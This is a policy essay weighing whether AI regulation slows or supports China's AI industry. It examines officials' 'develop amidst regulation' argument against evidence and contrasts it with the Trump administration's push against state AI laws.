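# Does regulation slow China's AI industry or help it grow? The official argument and the evidence

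## How a rule can slow an industry or help it, and who makes the rules in China

Chinese officials say that well-made rules help the country's artificial intelligence (AI) industry grow, while the US government usually describes AI regulation as a burden that slows companies down. China's treatment of its technology companies since late 2020 provides several cases for testing both claims.

### Brakes and complements

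A rule is a brake if its net effect is less investment, fewer products or slower technical progress than there would have been without it, and a complement if its net effect is more investment, use or progress. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so growth figures alone are not enough to determine which kind it is. An industry can grow by 20 percent a year under a brake if it would otherwise have grown by 30 percent, and it can shrink under a complement if it would otherwise have shrunk faster.

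People who evaluate regulation compare what happened with a baseline, their estimate of what would have happened without the rule. The Mercatus Center's *Baselines*, a guide to the practice of US federal agencies, says this estimate should be realistic and backed by evidence. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the US government's 2003 guidance on baselines with a proposed revision and found that both encourage agencies to forecast a "no-action" world. Both also ask agencies to consider how markets, outside conditions and other regulations are changing, and how far companies comply. Compliance matters because a rule that everyone ignores does little to slow an industry or help it.

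A net effect can also hide winners and losers. If a rule costs every company the same fixed sum for lawyers, tests and paperwork, a large company barely notices, but a startup may close and lose its customers to the large one. Economists measured something like this after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), came into force in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, wrote that such a law might favour large firms because they have more resources for compliance and because business customers may prefer large vendors for their better products. The economists tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and audience measurement. According to the journal version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, websites' use of vendors for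 EU residents fell by 15 percent in the week after enforcement began, while concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Websites had dropped small vendors more readily than big ones, and the vendors belonging to Google and Facebook gained relative share.

The GDPR slowed small vendors that lost their clients. Whether it helped Google is harder to say, since a larger share of a smaller market may be worth less than before. The answer also depends on when the effects are measured. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

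A rule that slows an industry at first can sometimes help it later. In the 1990s the economist Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can push companies into innovations that recover some or all of the cost of compliance, and perhaps more. Pollution is wasted material, so a company that has to cut it may find savings it had overlooked. Critics replied that a profit-seeking company would already have found those savings, and that Porter's evidence was anecdotal.

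In *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse (2001) estimated how changes in the strictness of environmental rules affected productivity in 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec from 1985 to 1994. Their proxy for strictness was the change in each sector's pollution-control investment as a share of its total cost. They measured the effect on the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs together) in the same year and in each of the next three, controlling for the business cycle, scale and workplace-safety rules. The four coefficients were −2.63, +0.41, +3.27 and +3.29, and the +0.41 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their running total is negative for the first two years, turns positive in the third and ends at about +4.3. A study covering only the first year or two would therefore have concluded that the rules slowed productivity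 growth, even though their estimated effect over all four years was positive.

This is weaker support for Porter than it looks. His argument implies the largest gains in the dirtiest industries, yet the estimated effect in the ten most polluting sectors over the whole period was large and negative. *Productivity and environmental regulation*, a review of the theory and the evidence, concluded that most studies find a rather negative effect on the firms subject to such rules, though it also listed many limitations of those studies. A delayed gain is possible, but anyone who claims one has to show evidence for it. Even if the gain arrives in the fourth year, a startup that runs out of money in the first won't benefit from it.

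### Three kinds of burden

People who say that regulation hurts Chinese technology companies can mean different things. The simplest is the cost of complying with a known rule. Since September 2025, for example, Chinese rules have required services to put visible labels on AI-generated content and embed tags in the files. Companies can estimate and budget for this work, and their domestic competitors have the same expense.

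Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing which conduct the authorities will punish, when or how heavily. It can do damage even without a penalty, because investors hold back and companies shelve products that might have been legal. These losses are hard to measure because they don't appear in compliance budgets. Vague drafting is one source of uncertainty. China's 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts, videos or goods a user sees, told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". That phrase is too vague to enforce, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. A clearer part of the same regulation led platforms to add a switch for turning recommendations off. Sudden enforcement is another source of uncertainty, as in China's campaign against internet platforms from late 2020 to 2022.

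Detailed requirements can reduce uncertainty even if complying with them remains burdensome, so a company might well prefer them to a short, vague rule. After China issued its generative AI rules in 2023, a standards body wrote detailed technical requirements to go with them. The Carnegie Endowment history calls the result "still highly burdensome" but says that it gave developers clearer ways to comply.

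Political control of content is another kind of burden. The state limits what a product may tell its users, so a chatbot's developer has to prevent disapproved answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen, for instance. This overlaps with the other burdens because it costs money and can create uncertainty, but better drafting would not remove it, because the authorities want the restriction. The same controls can also help Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment history notes that regulation and censorship shielded them from their major Western competitors, which helped them spread AI applications quickly at home.

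### The agencies

Four agencies matter most for the cases here, and they have different goals. Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, explains that ministries and agencies at their level have issued almost all of China's AI regulations, while the Communist Party and government bodies above them give political direction and approval.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and most AI services, and it has led the drafting and enforcement of the binding AI rules. For most of that time, its main concern has been what it calls content security, which means that AI must not disrupt the existing controls on online speech. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs, which gives it close access to the top leadership. Over roughly the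 past two years, Sheehan writes, the CAC and the bodies under it have widened their attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Two of those bodies published a risk framework in 2025 that also covers loss of human control over AI.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, wants growth. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported that NDRC officials said in November 2026 that China would deepen its "AI Plus" initiative through 2030, spreading AI across industries to create new sources of growth. After the American chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and exposed a gap with the United States, the leadership apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. The leadership never announced this, and Sheehan says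 it remains unclear how the coordination works and how effective it is. One sign of the NDRC's role is that since mid-2023 it has signed key AI regulations in second place, and signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese system. Another is that it has taken part in attempts to make officials assess in advance how new regulations will affect the economy, including business sentiment.

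The National Data Administration sits under the NDRC. The government created it in 2023 to put data to productive use, and gave it some of the CAC's power over data. On 26 November 2026 it opened a public consultation on draft data rules intended to support AI innovation. The agency's purpose is growth, but its draft also restricts AI companies. They must not infringe other people's privacy, trade secrets or copyright, a prohibition that Sina used as its headline (*国家数据局：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益*, 2026).

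The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is the antitrust authority, and it brought the 2021 case against the online retailer Alibaba. It also wants Chinese technical standards to be used at home and abroad. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) published SAMR's count of these standards, of which 29 are general, such as those on data governance and security, and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The count doesn't show how many companies abroad use them. Standards may well help the industry, because they let products from different makers work together. They can also favour incumbents, because a company that helps to write a standard is well placed to meet it, and SAMR developed the general standards with leading companies and research institutions.

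The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets industrial standards and approves vehicles, and it wants AI used in factories and products. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, partly through its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) treated the academy's work as an approach to AI governance separate from the CAC's. MIIT also leads on some rules. In April 2026, it issued trial measures with nine other agencies for the ethical review of AI research and development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

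These agencies have so far regulated AI one use at a time. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules for synthetic media, including deepfakes, in January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI services followed on 15 August 2023, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* records, and the labelling rules in September 2025. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes further measures in 2026 on ethics, agents and human-like AI. China had no general AI law as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Regulating one use at a time lets officials reuse a tool, such as the registry of algorithms, in each new regulation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out. A narrow rule doesn't affect a company's other products, but a company whose app recommends videos, generates images and answers questions has to satisfy several rules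 at once.

### What else was happening

It is hard to measure a Chinese rule's effect by comparing the industry before and after it, because almost every such comparison also covers at least one of four other events: the zero-Covid lockdowns, the property slump, US export controls on chips, and limits on foreign investment and overseas listings.

Lockdowns came in several rounds between 2020 and late 2022. Economic growth swung from 2.3 percent in 2020 to 8.4 percent in 2021, 3.1 percent in 2022 and 5.4 percent in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. Early lockdowns may also have pushed shoppers online. If so, the platforms' figures from just before the regulatory campaign were unusually good, and some decline was likely even without the campaign. The property market slumped during the same period. The developer Evergrande defaulted, property investment fell by 10 percent, and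 some local governments could not pay salaries. Consumers who feel poorer spend less on Alibaba, with or without antitrust enforcement.

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the advanced chips needed to train large AI models. According to the Carnegie Endowment history, the early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls. But nobody knew that at the time, and to investors in late 2022 the threat looked existential. A fall in AI investment that winter could therefore reflect fear of the US controls as easily as fear of Chinese regulation.

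Foreign money is the hardest of the four to separate from regulation, because both the Chinese and US governments restricted it. Chinese authorities opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company DiDi immediately after it listed its shares in the United States in 2021, a warning to any startup whose investors hoped to sell their shares in New York. Foreign investment in China turned negative in 2023. The US Treasury later limited American investment in Chinese technology, and many Chinese AI companies have struggled to raise capital without it. A chart of venture funding combines the effects of the DiDi investigation and the Treasury's limits, though only the investigation counts as Chinese regulation.

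The timing of the rules was also not random, which makes their effect hard to measure. The Carnegie Endowment history argues that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically and economically strong, and loosen it when they feel behind. That pattern rests on only a few turning points since 2017. If it is even partly right, strict rules tend to arrive near a peak and relief near a trough, so growth would often fall after tightening and recover after loosening even if the rules had no effect. For example, the loosening that followed ChatGPT's release came just as the lockdowns ended, which could also have raised growth.

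Researchers can get around some of this by comparing companies affected by a rule with similar companies that weren't, over the same months. Both groups went through the lockdowns and the property slump, so the difference in how they changed is a better estimate of the rule's effect. But if a crackdown on one kind of company scares investors away from the whole sector, the comparison group suffers too, and the estimate is too small. The estimate is too large if money and customers move from the regulated companies to the comparison group.

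## The Chinese argument that good regulation supports growth

On 18 October 2021, about a year into the platform campaign, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, that China must "regulate amidst development; and develop amidst regulation". Stanford University's DigiChina project translated the published text as *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (2022). Officials still use versions of the formula, now mostly when discussing AI.

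### From Xi's slogan to the ministries

Xi complained in 2021 that China's digital economy was "big but not strong, fast but not superior". He said some of its growth was unhealthy because it broke the law, threatened the country's economic and financial security and harmed the digital economy's own development. He wanted officials to promote development while also regulating it, by preventing platform monopolies and the "disorderly expansion of capital" and supervising companies from innovation to investment. But only two of the seven tasks he set concerned regulation at home. Four concerned developing core technologies, building data networks, digitising factories and farms, and expanding priority industries such as chips.

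The verb in the Chinese slogan, *guifan*, is broader than the English "regulate". The translators render it as "standardize" a few lines later, and it can mean bringing order to an industry's conduct in general.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang made this argument to a foreign audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He said that developing AI is like driving on an expressway, where drivers feel safe accelerating only if they are sure the brake works. In the terms defined earlier, Ding's brake is a complement because it lets the car go faster. The English accounts differ slightly. In *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), the brake has to be "functional", while in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025), the driver needs "control over the brakes system".

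The comparison works better if the driver is the state, because leaders who trust their ability to stop a technology are more willing to let it spread. If the driver is an AI company, the state controls the brake, and a company that can be stopped at any moment will probably slow down. Ding seems to have meant something like the first reading, because he added that China had robust regulatory systems and was confident of managing AI.

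Some evidence supports that reading. The Carnegie Endowment history links faster approvals to the CAC's growing confidence that it can control chatbots' content. Approvals rose from 64 generative AI services in 2023 to 238 in 2024, but the rules took effect only in August 2023, so the first figure covers less than five months. At the same pace, a full year would have brought about 170 approvals.

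Xi has since applied the formula directly to AI. In April 2025, at the Politburo's first session on AI since 2018, he called for Chinese superiority in the field, new laws and better monitoring of risks (*At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). At the Central Party School on 20 January 2026, he called AI "epoch-making" (date from Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech*). He compared it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned that China must not let it "spiral out of control" (*Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star).

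Ten days later, Xi told the Politburo that regulators should leave future industries room and manage them well. In the text published in the Party journal *Qiushi*, he asked officials to prepare for ethical failures, the misuse of data and technology escaping control, and to create a good environment for innovation.

Government agencies tend to stress the part of the formula that suits their job. In November 2025 Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, promised that China would "precisely set legal red lines" for AI. At the same forum, Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the CAC, called for stronger enforcement against illegal and abusive uses, China Daily reported. MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, described AI as a "robust growth driver" in March 2026, according to Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026). But Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC, the agency most concerned with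 growth, told reporters in November 2026 that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle, according to Caixin.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, takes a broad view of security. In a September 2026 article, he called for a risk control system to keep AI's development healthy and orderly, and listed dangers ranging from espionage and military affairs to social governance. One was hostile forces using generative AI to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary on the article in the French journal Le Grand Continent, concluded that the Party worries mostly about its hold on the political process. Two months before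 Chen's article, Xi had urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

So officials use the same formula to make two different claims. Ding argued that security serves development, just as a brake allows a car to go faster. Xi's two hands stand for two goals, each of which the Party values for its own sake. A rule that suppresses online rumours but harms the industry could fit Xi's claim, but it would not be an example of what Ding described. Evidence about growth can test only Ding's claim, because Xi's is not about growth.

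### Five premises

Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, has defended the growth claim most directly. He told the state broadcaster CGTN in 2024 that regulation would help the industry grow better, and that "if there is no such red line, the risk of its development is greater". He could have meant regulatory uncertainty, which a clear line would reduce, or a technical risk, since he went on to describe large models as a black box that might act against human beings. He offered no evidence for either in the interview.

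The speeches and the scholars' remarks rest on at least five premises: that known limits reduce investors' risk, that safe products win users, that curbing dominant firms opens markets, that rules steer capital towards technologies the state prefers, and that early rules prevent a crisis that would bring harsher ones. No official has set the argument out in this way. Any of the premises could be true while the rest are false, and they justify different rules.

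**Known limits.** An investor who knows what the state forbids can avoid it or estimate what a violation would cost. This assumes that the limits are precise and that regulators keep to them. When the AI company Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations and said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant. So written rules had not removed the uncertainty. But the warning is weak evidence of harm, because companies routinely list even remote risks in such filings, and the listing still valued Zhipu at more than $6 billion, according to The Star.

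Chinese lawyers have a saying that "small cases are adjudicated by law, while major cases are decided by politics". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang quotes it in the 2024 article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. If the saying is right, clear rules protect a startup in an ordinary dispute better than they protect a politically important company.

The premise is most convincing where the lack of a rule holds companies back. A developer that doesn't know who owns its training data can't tell investors whether its model infringes someone's rights. The National Data Administration's draft of November 2026 addresses this. According to Xinhua, its twelve measures would apply data property rights to AI companies' use of data and settle who is liable when data passes from one party to another. They would also encourage companies to pay for data, which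 would make the rights clearer but add a cost.

**Safe products.** Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued in January 2026 that the country that spreads AI through its economy most efficiently will win the AI race, whoever makes the breakthroughs. Ma reported in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* that Wu sees a "security trust barrier" standing in the way of that spread. Ordinary users need to know how safe a system is before they dare to use it. Power companies, banks and government offices also need to know how much damage its mistakes could do and who would be liable.

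Chinese consumers don't appear to be waiting for such assurances. Chen Yixin said, while warning about AI's dangers, that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. Gao Wen, the director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in March 2026 that everyone was worried about missing out and rushing to try an open-source agent nicknamed "the lobster", which takes over the user's computer.

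Wu's argument is more plausible for banks and power companies, which have more to lose, especially on liability. He said that false answers from large models are inevitable, so rules can't guarantee a bank an error-free system, but they can establish who pays for the errors. Political censorship is different, because a power company gains nothing when a chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen.

The argument for restraining dominant firms is that a platform that controls access to customers can exclude better rivals, so restraining it should let them in. This assumes that big companies block more startups than they finance or buy, and that investors see action against a giant as an opportunity for startups. Investors might instead see it as a limit on how large a startup can grow, and much of a startup's value lies in the chance that it becomes a giant too. Angela Zhang argues that erratic policy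 towards the platforms unnerved investors and deterred both investment in consumer technology and new entrants, which is the opposite of what the argument for restraint implies.

In his speech, Xi said he wanted to stop platforms from extending their monopolies, but he also asked officials to foster "ecosystem-leading enterprises with industry chain control power" in fields such as chips and telecoms equipment. He apparently objected to some kinds of dominance more than others. The premise justifies only antitrust rules, because filing and labelling requirements don't restrain large companies in particular and can favour them, as the EU's privacy law favoured the largest vendors.

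**Steering capital.** During the platform campaign, some Party leaders seem to have believed that strict regulation would not hold technology back much and might even help, by directing innovation towards strategically valuable uses, according to Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment history. The state was also willing to destroy an industry it disliked, as it did with for-profit tutoring. But money that leaves tutoring or online shopping can go abroad or into a bank deposit instead of into chips, and officials have to know which technologies deserve the money.

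China's experience with subsidies and public investment suggests that a government can pursue the same aim without restricting anyone. Chinese startups' share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, the year the government published its national AI plan. There was little AI regulation then. The plan can't explain the whole increase, because it came out only in July and private investors had their own reasons to invest in AI. The plan redirected an existing network of state venture funds that could reach inland regions where private capital was scarce. In his speech of 30 January 2026, Xi asked for long-term capital to invest early, in small companies and in "hard" technology, and listed taxes, finance and government purchasing as the means.

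If an unregulated industry eventually causes a disaster and the government overreacts, moderate rules now may hold back growth less than harsh ones later. Such an overreaction is plausible. Regulators slowed approvals for self-driving cars after a fatal crash in March 2025, and Angela Zhang expects the government to respond decisively once AI's dangers become clear, because failing to do so would damage its legitimacy.

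It is less certain that the early rules address the dangers that would cause such a crisis. Singer told the New York Times that Chinese AI rules focus more on information control and data protection, whereas California's new law makes companies plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, praises her country's rules for responding to "concrete and observable risks" rather than hypothetical ones. That may be a sensible way to write rules, but regulators who wait until a risk is observable are not acting as early as the argument requires, or anticipating risks as Xi asked them to in his January speech.

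### Chinese voices on the cost of rules

Liang acknowledged in his CGTN interview that people in the industry had complained that they were already developing too slowly and new norms would slow them further. Other Chinese scholars have taken that worry more seriously than he did.

After regulators softened the draft of the Interim Measures in 2023, Zhang Linghan published an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase already common in Party circles. The saying reverses Ding's point that China needs security in order to develop. It makes development a condition of security, presumably because a country that falls behind in technology cannot protect itself. Both views fit the pairing of development and security, but an official who takes the saying seriously has a reason to relax a rule that slows AI companies.

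Her 2026 article is more favourable to regulation, though it does not obviously contradict the earlier one. She defends a "small, fast and targeted" approach. The Interim Measures, for example, focus on services and leave developers room to keep improving the underlying models. She also expects the narrow rules to lead towards a broader legal framework eventually.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University was blunter, telling the New York Times that China does not want "strict rules, especially hard law, to harm companies' incentives to innovate". Hard law means binding legislation with penalties, unlike voluntary standards and guidelines. His remark was about what the government wants and doesn't establish how much harm hard law does, but it would make little sense if officials thought strict rules generally helped companies innovate.

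Gao warned against both leaving new technologies unchecked and stifling them with over-regulation. At the same political meetings in March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, called security and innovation "two wings of one body", according to Economic Daily. Rules that require more security could bring his company customers. Such rules could help the cybersecurity industry grow, but AI companies might be paying for that growth.

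In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao (2025), another Fudan scholar, defends the two-hands approach but concedes that improper governance could stifle innovation. He points to more than 4,500 AI companies, a core industry worth nearly 600 billion yuan and almost 249 million users of registered generative AI services, and concludes that China has shown the balance is possible. Without a baseline, though, we can't tell from these figures whether the rules helped.

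In *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview about AI far more capable than people, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should be the top priority. The interview appeared under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Someone who accepts that headline doesn't need regulation to speed AI up, because slower development may be acceptable for the sake of safety.

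### Two outside readings

Singer and Sheehan's cycle of tightening and loosening implies that Chinese leaders face a trade-off between control and growth, contrary to the official slogan. They divide the period since 2017 into four eras. Until early 2020, leaders believed China was behind, so they spent heavily and regulated little. Regulators then cracked down, at a time when Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition and the economy was rebounding from the first lockdowns. They loosened controls after ChatGPT's release, when the economy was also weak. The fourth era began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones.

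This history fits poorly with the official argument, because leaders who thought that regulation promoted growth would have little reason to relax it when growth was poor. A defender could answer that *good* regulation helps and that the relaxed rules of 2023 were better than the draft they replaced. That may be right, but a defender who says so accepts that the stricter draft would have slowed growth, which is close to what the critics say.

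The account works less well for the period since 2025, as the paper acknowledges. Technological confidence and economic growth had previously risen and fallen together, so both pointed towards tightening or both towards loosening. After DeepSeek's success, the leadership was confident about AI but the economy remained weak, so the two causes now pull in opposite directions. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups in the first quarter of 2025 was almost 50 percent lower than a year earlier. Yet there were signs of tighter control around DeepSeek itself. Provincial officials reportedly screened its prospective investors, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The theory can't predict which policy will follow unless it specifies which cause is stronger.

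Angela Zhang argues that China's generative AI rules and several local AI laws do little to protect the public and mainly signal support for the industry. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's argument that laws influence people partly by giving them information and helping them coordinate, apart from any fear of punishment.

She illustrates the idea with an older case. Chinese law restricts foreign investment in internet companies, so for two decades nearly all of them raised money abroad through an offshore holding company linked by contracts to the business in China. The authorities neither approved nor banned the arrangement. In 2015 a draft foreign investment law proposed stricter controls on it, but the final version in 2019 omitted them. Many investors took the omission as a sign that the government would tolerate the arrangement, even though its legal status was still unclear.

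A law can be a better signal than a speech because it is harder to produce. Chinese ministries often contradict one another in public, but they have to compromise to pass a law, so investors can learn from it what the government as a whole is prepared to support. Zhang applies the same reasoning to the Interim Measures. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the final text commits the government to giving development and security equal importance and has a new section supporting innovation.

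Zhang also gives reasons to expect lenient regulation. The Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would hurt its own interests. US chip controls and a weak economy made strict regulation even less attractive. The large exception is information control, which remains strict. She thinks leniency elsewhere could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but regulators might recognise a serious danger too late to reverse it.

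Her own evidence does not entirely fit the word "lenient". The Interim Measures require a security assessment before the launch of any public service that could shape public opinion, and Zhang wrote that no other country had such a licensing requirement. Shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, which is unlikely to have encouraged their developers. Her judgement that the rules offer the public little also predates the 2026 measures on human-like AI. According to Zhang Linghan, these require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to give extra protection to children and the elderly.

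If Angela Zhang is right, some Chinese AI rules complement growth, but Ding's comparison doesn't explain why. Ding said that companies and officials can move faster because the state is able to stop them. In Zhang's account, the rules reassure investors that the state would prefer not to stop companies, except over political matters.

### Whether the formula explains anything

Officials have used the language of development and security to justify the platform campaign, the softer chatbot rules of 2023 and the new rules since 2025. A critic can fairly object that because this language fits both tighter and looser regulation, it doesn't explain why officials chose either. An investor in 2021 could not have predicted from the phrase "regulate amidst development" whether to expect a fine or a subsidy.

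One answer is that Xi was giving instructions, which don't have to predict anything. Angela Zhang describes a bureaucracy in which officials answer to those above them and adjust enforcement to the leadership's current preferences. A change of emphasis can be informative there even when the formula stays the same. Xi stressed monopolies and disorderly capital in 2021, but in January 2026 he stressed leaving room for new industries and preparing for technology to escape control. Investors could reasonably pay attention to that change. However, it is much easier to find the right emphasis in a speech after the policy is known, and anyone who defends the formula this way gives up the claim that it shows regulation is good for growth.

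The premises are easier to test because each could turn out to be false. If curbing dominant firms opens markets, more startups should enter markets where regulators acted than enter similar markets where they didn't. If rules steer capital, investment should rise in the favoured industries by roughly as much as it falls in the others. If known limits reassure investors, funding should hold up better after a precise rule than after a vague one.

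Even these tests fail if "growth" has no fixed definition. Liang said that regulation helps the industry develop "better", and Xi speaks of "healthy" development. Wang Xi, an economist at Peking University, calls governance an "institutional foundation", but he wants it to make AI socially beneficial and economically inclusive (Liu, 2026, *AI governance can safeguard innovation and inclusive growth, says Peking University scholar*). An industry could be all of these things and still be smaller than it would have been without the rules, and some people would prefer that. But if officials can describe any lost investment as disorderly capital, no loss can count as evidence against their argument. The measures of growth therefore have to be chosen before anyone looks at the results.

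## The American argument that regulation slows AI, and who disputes it

Vice-President JD Vance compared AI with the steam engine at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, almost a year before Xi did. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the technology, according to Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. Xi was instead concerned that AI must not spiral out of control.

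### Washington's case, from Paris to Shenzhen

Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme of a British summit in 2023. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reported that he also criticised the European Union's technology laws, including its AI Act. He said too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a break with earlier summits. Hardly anyone favours excessive regulation, so the dispute is over how much regulation is excessive.

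The White House turned the speech's theme into a programme in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In his opening statement, Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. The first chapter is titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal, as quoted by Construction Dive. According to News From The States, the plan proposed that officials ask businesses and the public which federal rules were hindering AI. It also suggested withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI laws, though without preventing states from passing reasonable ones.

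Earlier that month, the Senate had refused to go further, voting 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill after Senator Ted Cruz failed to win support for a compromise.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that was published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he raised three objections to state AI laws, only the first of which is mainly about speed. He argued that the laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is hardest on startups. He also argued that they increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and he singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. His third objection was that some of the laws reach beyond the state's borders.

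A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on pressure. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the commerce secretary to publish a list of the onerous ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave certain ones alone, including those on child safety and on a state's own use of AI.

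Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 are harder to reconcile with one another. On 13 September, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He added soon afterwards that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). A week later, at a gathering of AI executives, he said he preferred self-regulation to government rules (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, 2026).

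In November Trump at first sounded more open to regulation. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that he left the level of safeguards unclear. On 19 November, ten days after that report, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported both remarks.

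Trump could hold both views if guardrails are light, voluntary or shared with China. But he has not defined either term, and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) found no specific rule or proposal in the published excerpts of his speech. American startups can learn little about the rules they will face from "no robust regulation", which is about as vague as China's "regulate amidst development".

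### Time, money and fifty states

The U.S. government's argument holds only if complying with rules takes enough time and money to matter, separate state laws multiply that burden, and China keeps advancing in AI in the meantime.

Regulation certainly takes companies some time and work, but how much depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a few employees some weeks, whereas waiting for a regulator's approval can delay a product for months. Trump's order doesn't estimate either. It credits his removal of barriers with "trillions of dollars of investments", but that figure, like the Chinese figures on AI companies and users, has no baseline. American companies were already spending heavily on data centres before he took office.

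A patchwork of state laws is a problem when the laws contradict one another or each require separate lawyers and paperwork. Where they merely overlap, a company can often follow the strictest one everywhere. State-by-state regulation creates only as many regimes as there are legislatures that act, although Trump wrote that it creates fifty "by definition". His concern for startups is reasonable, but a single national standard wouldn't necessarily help them. The EU's privacy law was one law for the whole bloc, yet it was harder on small vendors than on large ones.

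The order may also have added to the uncertainty it was meant to reduce. A company preparing for a state law in 2026 had to guess whether the federal government would sue to overturn it, whether the state would stop enforcing it to keep its funding, and whether Congress would replace it. The dispute over the rules puts this burden on companies whichever side wins.

Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would protect children, prevent censorship and respect copyright, and he wrote that a "carefully crafted" one could ensure that the United States won the AI race. This resembles the Chinese government's argument that regulation can help the industry. Whether a light national standard would help depends on what it is compared with. It probably would help compared with fifty conflicting laws, but it might still slow the industry slightly compared with no rules at all. The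 two governments' claims are closer than they sound, partly because each usually compares its preferred rules with something worse.

### Whether China is waiting

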